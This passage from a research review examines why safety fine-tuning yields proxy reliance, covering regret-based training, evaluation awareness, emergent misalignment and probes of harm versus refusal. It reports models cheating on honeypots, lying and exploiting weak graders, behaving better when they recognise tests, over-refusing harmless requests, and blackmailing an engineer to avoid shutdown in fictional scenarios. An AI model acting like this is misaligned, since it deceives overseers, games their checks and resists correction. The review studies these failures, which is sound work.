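In minimax regret training, an adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. An agent that always runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to look for it. An adversary that looked for low rewards instead could get stuck on impossible levels, where every agent scores zero and there is nothing to learn. Regret on those levels is also zero, so a regret-based adversary has no reason to pick them.

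Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings an agent's worst-case regret within a small amount of the lowest possible, the agent's reward will be within the same amount of the best possible on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. This holds no matter how rarely the original training set included levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal.

Practical versions of the method fall short of this. In the corner game, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The best version worked in all three games even at 0.001%, but it used a graph algorithm to calculate the best achievable reward on each level, which is rarely possible outside small mazes. A more realistic version used the highest reward earned in any earlier attempt at the level. This fails if the agent has never done well on a level, because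 the estimated regret is then too low. In the game with keys and chests, one method using this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

The adversary also has to find distinguishing levels before it can repeat them. In most of the experiments, it could select levels or make small edits, but these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, the method sometimes worked even though the original training set had no distinguishing levels.

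Agents that trained only on distinguishing levels learned the true goals, so those goals weren't too hard to learn. Starvation is one possible reason the other agents didn't. Once an agent reliably reaches the corner, levels with the cheese there provide almost no further signal. Levels with the cheese elsewhere could correct it, but an agent that heads straight for the corner seldom finds that cheese, so it seldom gets the reward it would need to learn from. The proxy would then be cutting off the learning signal by reducing exploration, even though the agent was still failing on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't track the gradient, and their theorem doesn't depend on any such mechanism. Regret-based training also supplies more counterexamples, which would help with either starvation or underspecification.

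Applying the method to safety training would require an adversary that can find the equivalent of a misplaced coin, such as a harmful request in mild language. It would also require a reward that is correct in those unusual cases. The paper assumes such a reward, but a reward model that tends to score vague answers highly might not provide one.

### "This looks like a test"

Safety training and safety evaluations put models in artificial situations, so a model could learn to behave well when a situation looks artificial. It would then be using the look of a test as a proxy for what should govern its behaviour, such as whether an action breaks a restriction the user has set. If every situation in training looks like a test, the data can't show that the good behaviour should continue outside tests.

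Recent models often recognise evaluations. The evaluator Apollo Research saw signs of this in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the trade news site Forkast. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports, among its main findings, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI's future models will probably recognise evaluations all the time unless the company changes course.

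Good test results would be harder to interpret if models could recognise tests, but a model can recognise a test without relying on that to decide how to behave. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what we would expect if they behaved well only when they thought someone was testing them.

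In a further experiment, telling a model what an evaluation was measuring substantially improved its behaviour when the description was right and made it substantially worse when the description was wrong. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning also had the largest gaps between evaluation and real use. These models apparently responded to what a test seemed to be about, and little to the fact of being tested.

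A small experiment on a newer model seems to point the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. However, the line also told the model that its behaviour was being measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding better than it first appears. Adding a line that mentions a benchmark but gives no hint of its purpose could separate the two explanations.

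Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts across all of peralice's honeypots, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring system, and peralice judged that it lied and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. One would expect these results if Fable 5.2's good behaviour depended partly on recognising honeypots. However, they come from a couple of days' work that peralice calls very tentative, and one ordinary task is not enough to establish the pattern.

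Neither the system card nor these experiments show gradient starvation. The card's finding is about recognition, and the experiments tested finished models and did not track how they learned. A model that cheats less after one added line can evidently do the task honestly, which counts against the idea that it never learned to. To show that test-like cues had crowded out a more general honesty, researchers would again need to compare these models with models trained without those cues.

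## When does fine-tuning change broad traits instead of narrow cues?

The fine-tuned models discussed so far mostly learned something narrower than their trainers intended, such as refusing requests that contain certain words. Fine-tuning can also have broader effects than intended. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on subjects that never came up in fine-tuning.

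### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers suggested violence as a way to make money quickly or told users to electrocute themselves (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

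The misalignment rate depended on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for their interesting answers, but only 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026). The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational control is the more informative one. A model can fit either insecure dataset by learning to write flawed code, so that skill can't be what made the model misbehave elsewhere. But showing a student a vulnerability is helpful, while hiding one in a program that someone plans to use is harmful, and the model's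 behaviour changed only in the harmful case. (Inoculation prompting, a remedy that supplies an excuse for the bad behaviour during training, relies on the same difference.)

### How common is it?

Wang and colleagues reproduced the result and got a stronger one by training models on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and personal finance. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Correct advice in the same areas had no such effect. Training on text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model was slightly misaligned beforehand or became slightly incoherent, so synthetic data may exaggerate the problem.

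The effect varies widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code and reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Among 12 open models, only two, each with over 200 billion parameters, showed it with both random seeds. Three others showed it with one seed.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. They excluded test prompts on the same subject as the training data, and expressed each change as a share of the largest increase possible:

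shift = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is a shift of 0.5.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

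Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed. Part of Ministral's shift may come from lost ability, since it also dropped 6.7 points on capability tests. Qwen3.8-27B may have shifted less only because the fine-tuning method modified a limited part of its unusual architecture.

Fine-tuning on insecure code, the original trigger, produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight original questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18. A model can therefore pass the standard test and still have changed. The 0.00 rate fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that insecure code reliably affects only very large models, since none of these models has more than 70 billion parameters.

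### Why a broad trait can be easier to learn

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into many directions, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They built it from activations on pretraining text, then checked which directions became more active after training on bad advice. One direction, which they call the "toxic persona", affected the misbehaviour most. Shifting the original model's activations along this direction caused misalignment, and shifting the fine-tuned models' activations the opposite way suppressed the misalignment.

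In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related directions in four open models. Pushing activations along a single direction could raise misalignment to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with these directions and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

So these models seem to have learned during pretraining what a malicious character is like. In Lovering and colleagues' terms, the character was already easy to extract when fine-tuning began. Wang and colleagues found further support for this in reinforcement learning, where rewarding incorrect answers also caused broad misalignment, even though a reward contains far less information than thousands of written examples. They conclude that such misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already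 represents it.

A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice could learn a narrow solution, giving bad advice only about money, or a general one, giving bad advice about everything. The training data fit both, so this is another case of underspecification. The narrow solution requires the model to link harmfulness to one subject and keep it out of all other answers, although this solution may look simpler to a person.

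Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that the general solution is much easier to reach. They compared solutions by efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). An efficient solution gets a low loss from a small change to the model, and a stable one keeps its low loss when the model is slightly disturbed.

The logistic regression example shows why efficiency matters. To reach 99% confidence, the classifier needs a weight of about 1.5 on a feature with a strength of 3, but a weight of 4.6 on a feature with a strength of 1. Training reaches the smaller weight sooner, and weight decay penalises it less. If general malice is like the stronger feature and malice confined to finance is like the weaker one, training will favour general malice even though the data does not require it.

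In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset to find a less harmful solution. None combined a similar or lower training loss with better behaviour on other subjects. A narrow solution may still exist, but changing the schedule wasn't enough to find it.

A trainer can push towards a narrow solution by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested such a KL penalty on harmless tasks as well. The model still learned to solve algebra problems that used the standard meanings of the operators, but it couldn't learn any of the three further levels of the task. The penalty apparently blocked new learning in general, so it is a crude way to make learning narrow.

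In networks trained from scratch, the easiest features to learn were ones like colour or the value of a single bit. These results suggest that pretraining can make much more abstract features easy to use, including a whole type of character. Simplicity bias can therefore lead a pretrained model to learn either a broad trait or a keyword rule.

Gradient starvation could in principle keep a model from learning the narrow solution if the general one lowered the loss first, but the timing doesn't clearly support this. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, in the runs that became misaligned, models had learned an average of 93% of the narrow task, writing insecure code, by the last checkpoint before broad misalignment became statistically detectable. However, the broad trait may have been growing from the start and only later become strong enough to affect unrelated answers. Zhang and colleagues'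 results fit this better, since misalignment in most of their runs increased gradually as the training loss fell.

A superficial cue can also prevent a broad change. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless fine-tuning data shifted a model's wider behaviour only if the required change was large and no surface shortcut could account for it.

### Training on reasons

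If bad examples can spread a bad trait, good examples might spread a good one. But a refusal or a well-behaved action fits many rules the model could learn. Adding reasons to the training answers narrows down the rules, because the reasons can identify the intended feature. Kim and Kim found that refusals consisting only of reasons caused the least over-refusal.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching base models to refuse. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. The second, reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, used the same prompts, but the training answers included reasoning written by GPT-4o before the safety decision. The third, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as DPO does, but doesn't need a reference model.

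| Model | Training | Harmful prompts answered, StrongREJECT | Harmful prompts answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| | With reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Supervised | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| | With reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
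| Qwen3 8B | Supervised | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| | With reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

After training with reasoning, all three models complied with fewer harmful requests on StrongREJECT and refused fewer harmless ones on XSTest. A change in caution alone would have improved one result and worsened the other, so the reasoning probably helped the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But it made little difference on WildJailbreak, whose harmful prompts are worded to get past refusals. Gemma also scored lower on a general knowledge test after training with reasoning (40–44%) than after ordinary fine-tuning (53–55%).

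ORPO training produced the fewest answers to harmful prompts on both benchmarks, but it used a different set of training prompts, so the method may not fully explain the result. Nguyen and colleagues detected over-refusal by searching for stock phrases, which could miss some over-refusals by the models trained with reasoning if they refused in less standard language.

They also measured each model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasons. This suggests that training with reasons changes how a model arrives at a refusal. It's weaker evidence that the model understands harm differently, because the activations may differ only because the model is about to write out its reasoning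 instead of refusing straight away.

### Principles and demonstrations

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested the effect of reasons on Claude Sonnet 4, a model already in use. They studied agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own does something seriously harmful to protect itself or its goals. In one fictional scenario, the model blackmails an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training and averaged its misalignment rate over three such tests.

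| Further training | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the right setting had surprisingly little effect. Examples that also explained the action helped much more, but the explanations were not the only difference. To get better answers, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions about values such as honesty, then removed those instructions before training, so the answers may also have differed in tone and judgement. Results from the advice data also depended heavily on its quality. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution,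 Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, the misalignment rate was 19%.

The advice data are the best evidence here that fine-tuning can teach more than surface cues. In training, a user had the dilemma and Claude only discussed it. In the tests, Claude itself had the dilemma and could act on it with software tools. Despite these large surface differences, the advice data worked as well as about 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests.

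Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests and had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, but this is what one would expect if Sonnet 4.5 had partly learned to recognise the scenario.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) kept the fine-tuning data the same and varied what the model had learned beforehand. Two copies of a Llama base model were first trained on documents explaining why an assistant might prefer certain cheeses. The first copy's documents based the preferences on affordability, and the second's based them on pro-American values. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same statements, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable art and transport,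 and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

The fine-tuning data were identical, so they couldn't have determined which value the model learned. The earlier documents had made one explanation more available than the other. This directly shows that training before fine-tuning can determine what a model learns from an underspecified dataset.

Li and colleagues also applied the method to agentic misalignment in two Qwen models. The documents explained principles, for example why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and the models were fine-tuned on simple conversations.

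| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

With enough fine-tuning data, reasoning alone caught up on Qwen3. Li and colleagues also started with five bare rules and added either the reasons behind them or a similar amount of text with more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misalignment, but the reasons worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with more detailed rules.

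Adding reasons to the data makes it less ambiguous and also slows saturation. Either effect could explain why reasons help, so these successes don't show that gradient starvation was the original problem.

### Values, or behaviour that generalises more widely?

There is strong evidence that fine-tuning can change behaviour well beyond the training data, but much weaker evidence that the models learned values, if a value must guide behaviour consistently when irrelevant details change.

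A model's name can act as a narrow cue. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have belonged to a character that the name prompted it to play. Models they trained on documents about Claude's constitution still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Claude Opus 4.5 also answered the two questions differently.

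However, the models that remembered the constitution best also tended to answer open questions in line with it and to blackmail less. That makes pure memorisation unlikely, and Kutasov and colleagues reasonably say only that the models had "somewhat" internalised the content.

Emergent misalignment also seems to vary between models rather than being a single change in values. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight original questions, Domingues and colleagues found that 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. For example, one model might have become much more deceptive and another more discriminatory. They also cite work in which remedies only hid the misalignment, leaving this broad trait tied to a narrow cue, so the models passed standard tests but misbehaved in a particular context.

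The misalignment can also be quick to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. This suggests that the insecure-code training had changed which existing character the model adopted, without erasing the others.

How quickly safe training reverses misalignment may depend on surface details such as answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated risky and safe financial advice while training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. At first, about 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and the model then stayed well behaved through another round of it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

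## How can starvation be told apart from other causes of proxy reliance?

Changing one feature of the data and keeping the rest the same, as Rao and colleagues did with answer length, can also separate the possible causes of proxy reliance. This takes several tests, because a model that never learned to judge harm can give the same answers as one that judges harm correctly but bases its answers on alarming words.

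### Crossing the cue with the intent

The simplest test measures only how much a model relies on the proxy. Researchers write harmful and harmless requests, each in alarming and in mild wording, and count how often the model refuses each of the four combinations. The refusal rates below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Request | Model that judges intent | Model that follows alarming words | Model that weighs both | Model that needs both |
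|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful, mild words | 96% | 4% | 45% | 5% |
| Harmless, alarming words | 4% | 96% | 60% | 5% |
| Harmless, mild words | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Only the two middle rows distinguish these models. The effect of the cue is the refusal rate for alarming wording minus the rate for mild wording, averaged across harmful and harmless requests. For the model that weighs both features, alarming wording adds 53 and 58 points, or 55.5 on average. Harmful intent adds 38 and 43 points, or 40.5 on average, so this model relies more on wording than on intent.

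The averages can be misleading. In the model that needs both features, each has an average effect of 48 points, although neither does much alone. This model would do very well on an over-refusal benchmark but still answer harmful requests that are mildly worded. The small networks in Lovering and colleagues' preliminary experiment learned a very similar rule, so these requests are worth writing.

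In Xue and colleagues' study, the rewrite that removed the harm from the filing-cabinet request also added "legally and securely", so a model could answer it because of those reassuring words. Using several rewrites of each request, some without such words, would reduce this problem. The token sensitivity score can suggest which words to vary. Like scrambling one feature at a time, though, these tests show only what affects the output after training.

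### Refusals and safe answers are different measurements

The result also depends on what counts as a refusal. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless data and gave them 1,840 harmful prompts. They used one automated judge, Llama Guard 3, to check whether each response was harmful, and another, from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, to check whether the model had complied.

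After training on general instructions, the models complied more often than they produced harmful content, so some of the compliant answers were safe. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, the two measures often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth pass through the data, harmfulness fell while compliance rose overall. A researcher using only the harmfulness judge could have concluded that further training made the model safer, while one using only the compliance judge could have concluded the opposite.

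Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes responded incoherently to the safety prompts, giving only a single letter, and Llama Guard classified many of these letters as unsafe. Measured safety also depended on the choice of prompts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on maths looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on prompts from another benchmark, BeaverTails.

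For the two-by-two test, this means scoring harmful requests by whether the answer contains harmful content, and harmless requests by whether the model helped. Suppose a model responds "I can't" to a harmful request in alarming words, but responds to a mildly worded one by explaining the danger. A count of refusals would make the model look dependent on alarming words, even if it had detected the harm both times. Refusal counts are still useful for studying how the model responds, if someone reads a sample of the answers.

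### Training without the cue

To find out whether the cue caused the failure, researchers need to train the same starting model twice, once on the original examples and once on those examples with the cue removed. They then test both copies on requests that have the intended feature but no cue, and on requests where the feature and the cue conflict.

| Trained with the cue | Trained without the cue | Likely explanation |
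|---|---|---|
| Doesn't learn the intended feature | Learns it | The cue kept the model from learning it |
| Doesn't learn it | Doesn't learn it | The feature is too hard, or there are too few data |
| Learns it, but follows the cue in conflicts | Learns it | The cue outvotes the intended feature |

Shah and colleagues' slab experiments fit the top row, since the networks learned the slabs only after the researchers had removed the linear feature.

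Learning can be a matter of degree. In the logistic regression example, the classifier trained with the proxy reached only 61% confidence on the intended feature alone. Without the proxy, it would have reached about 90% after the same number of steps. Both versions classify every example with only the intended feature correctly, so an accuracy test would put the classifier in the bottom row. Researchers therefore need to compare confidence as well as accuracy, after the same number of steps and again once each copy has reached the same training loss.

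The result in the top row isn't enough to identify starvation as the cause. A third training run could test for it by keeping the cue but stopping the gradient from fading, as in the two-moons problem. If the model then learns the intended feature, starvation becomes much more likely. If it still doesn't, even though the gradient stays large, the cue is interfering for some other reason, such as a bias toward solutions with small weights.

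### Removing a cue from text

This control is easy with slabs but hard with language, because removing the word "bomb" from a request usually removes the harm too. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of feature. Extra exclamation marks have little to do with the right answer, so a researcher can delete them. Word overlap between two sentences, however, combines with other features, such as word order, to determine how the sentences relate. Alarming words are more like word overlap, since "kill" doesn't make a request harmful by itself but can do so in combination with the next word, as in "kill a person" rather than "kill a process".

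Removing a cue can change what a model learns about other features, even when the removal is clean, as *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows with linear regression. Suppose the right answer is 2a + 2b, the cue equals a + b, and the only training example has a = 1 and b = 0. Without the cue, the smallest weights that fit this example give the prediction 2a, which ignores b. With the cue, they give a + cue, or 2a + b, which is closer to the right answer. So if a model fails without the cue, the reason may be that the cue was helping, rather than that the intended feature is too hard to learn.

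Planting a cue is often easier than removing one. Researchers could take safety data with no obvious shortcut, make a copy with a meaningless word added to every harmful prompt, train a model on each version, and compare the two. This would show whether a cue *can* crowd out judgement of harm during fine-tuning, but not whether alarming words do. The opening word in *Safety Mirage* is a more natural case. It had nothing to do with harm, so researchers could rephrase the openings and retrain the model without changing the rest of the queries.

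Adding harmless prompts that contain the alarming words is no substitute for removing the cue, because those prompts also correct underspecification.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Behaviour can't always show whether an intended feature is missing or only outweighed by other features, so researchers also examine the model's internal representations. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied whether a chat model represents harmfulness separately from refusal.

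Researchers recorded activations in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few tokens later, after the chat template's closing markers. At each position, they found the typical activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which group the activations resembled when the model made a mistake.

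| The model's mistake | Closer group at the end of the request | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless request | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |
| Answers a harmful request | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |

The activations tended to group by harm at the end of the request, but by the end of the prompt they grouped by what the model was about to do.

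The difference between the average activations of the two groups gives a direction at each place, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Pushing the activations for a harmless request along either direction could make the model refuse it. To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The model answered "No" for a request about making a cake. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but pushing along the refusal direction did not change it.

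Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. The cake example is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because "No" is itself a word of refusal. When asked the same question about making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and their slides show that pushing along the refusal direction changed this to "No". The direction seems to favour refusing words whatever they mean in context. So the experiment shows that the two directions do different things, but not that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged.

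Even so, the mistakes are hard to explain if these models never learned the intended feature. When they refused a harmless request, they had often represented it as harmless a few tokens earlier. Fine-tuning them to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harmfulness signal. In the over-refusals, the intended feature seems to be present, but something else determines the answer. Starvation could still have contributed by leaving the connection between that feature and the refusal too weak. This is also the version of the starvation explanation that the experiments on refitting the last layer don't rule out.

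*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation in five model families. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in the late layers, so a study of only the middle layers could miss the separation.

The feature also seems to exist before safety training. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, trained simple decoders (usually called probes) on 12 small models, including base models, chat models and chat models whose refusals had been removed. The best decoders reached an average AUC of 0.982 from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and removing a model's refusals changed the score by at most 0.003. In three of the four model families, a direction found in the base model worked almost as well in the chat model, so safety training did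 not need to teach the model to recognise harm in prompts like these.

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports the opposite for the prompts that matter most here, harmless ones that the model refused. Decoders separated ordinary harmless prompts from malicious ones but classified the refused harmless prompts much as they did malicious ones. The model may misjudge those prompts as malicious. But if the activations came from the end of the full prompt, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the overlap could instead reflect the model's upcoming refusal.

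### Decoders take shortcuts too

Like any classifier, a decoder can rely on a proxy. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and got over 98% accuracy on prompts similar to the training data. On new datasets, the decoders' accuracy often collapsed. One decoder scored 99.4% on data like its training set but detected 1.2% of the harmful prompts in another benchmark. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the decoders on the original data.

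They then replaced the harmful content of the prompts but kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The decoders labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts harmless. When the researchers also rephrased the harmless prompts, accuracy returned to between 83% and 100%, so the decoders had evidently learned sentence patterns.

This doesn't show that the models lack a representation of harm, because a decoder learns whatever separates its own training examples. If those examples are dangerous questions and ordinary instructions, the decoder's task is underspecified in the same way as refusal training. Training and testing decoders on pairs of prompts that differ in little besides intent addresses this problem. Llorente-Saguer had to strip the final punctuation from every prompt, because nearly all the harmful ones ended in a full stop and most of the harmless ones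 didn't.

Llorente-Saguer's decoders did carry over to new benchmarks, including harmless prompts that look harmful. The two studies used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. AUC depends only on how the decoder ranks the prompts, whereas accuracy also drops if all the scores shift on a new dataset. Llorente-Saguer also warns against over-interpreting a direction. Two ways of reading the same layer gave directions 73 degrees apart, and both separated the prompts well. A decoder therefore finds one way to extract the feature, but the model may use another.

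A network with random weights is a good control because it can't have learned anything about harm. Maruyama and Pace, in *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, tested 39 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model, from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. Decoder scores were already very high near the start. Rewording the test prompts lowered some early scores from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, though the scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. The random network scored near chance only when the harmless prompts kept the grammar of the harmful ones, and scores on this test rose as training went on.

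Their checkpoints also cover the stage where starvation would have to occur. The harmfulness directions changed more between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned one than at any other point. Pushing the finished model's activations towards harm made it refuse almost everything, but pushing them away from harm lowered refusals only modestly. This is consistent with harm being one of several things that can trigger a refusal.

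Decoders would be most useful in combination with the cue-removed control. If the intended feature is equally easy to decode whether or not the training data contained the cue, the cue didn't prevent the model from representing that feature. Decoding the cue itself is less informative. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* cites an earlier finding that a cue can be easier to extract from a model trained on balanced data, where the cue is less useful. Mohammad's *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports that surface form appears in early layers and intent becomes clear later, so a decoder applied to an early layer is more likely to find the cue.

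### Measuring the gradient for intent

Starvation is a claim about training, and the most direct evidence would come from following the gradient. Lu and colleagues use an equation that helps to show what to measure. For the first token of an answer, the effect of training on prompt x on the answer to another prompt x′ is roughly

change ∝ step size × similarity(x′, x) × remaining error on x

The similarity is the neural tangent kernel for the two prompts. Suppose x is a harmful request in alarming words and x′ is one in mild words. If the similarity is 0.6 and the error is 0.5, the product is 0.3. Once the model refuses x with 99% confidence, the error is about 0.01 and the product falls to 0.006. If starvation is the cause, the product should fall like this while the model still answers x′ instead of refusing it. If the similarity had been close to zero from the start, x′ would never have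 received much gradient, and starvation wouldn't be the explanation.

Lu and colleagues tracked the similarity throughout fine-tuning, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. That was the right measurement for studying refusals that spread too widely. Testing for starvation would also require tracking the remaining error and including harmful prompts in mild language.

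Researchers can measure the gradient for each feature with matched pairs of requests. For two requests that differ only in intent, they can calculate how much the next training step would widen the gap between the refusal probabilities. They can do the same for two requests that differ only in wording. Under starvation, the wording gap should grow first, and each step should then widen the intent gap less and less while that gap is still small. If the training data lacks the wording cue, training should keep widening the intent gap until the model has learned to separate the pair.

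The size of the whole gradient is a poor test for starvation. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, measured the gradient on a Llama 3 model's output layer for four harmful prompts with different training answers. It was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence and 7.3 for safe answers written for each prompt. The tailored answers had a small gradient because the model already assigned them fairly high probability, before training on any cue could have reduced the error. In a related experiment, models learned the fixed refusal and an unrelated fixed sentence equally fast, within about 100 steps, on both familiar and new harmful prompts. This speed shows how easy a constant answer is to learn, but it doesn't show which feature triggers the answer.

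Training scores can look perfect when behaviour hasn't changed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a DPO run in which a small Portuguese model ranked essentially all its training pairs correctly, yet the answers it wrote freely didn't change at all. Researchers who record gradients therefore need to run the behavioural test as well.

### Learning from a few conflicting examples

Researchers can also test how quickly training on a few counterexamples corrects a finished model. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) introduced this method for language models that did badly on deliberately difficult tests. If a small amount of training on such examples closes the gap between the model's scores on the original and difficult tests, without lowering the original score, the original data probably lacked variety. If the score on the difficult test doesn't improve, the model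 may be unable to handle the task.

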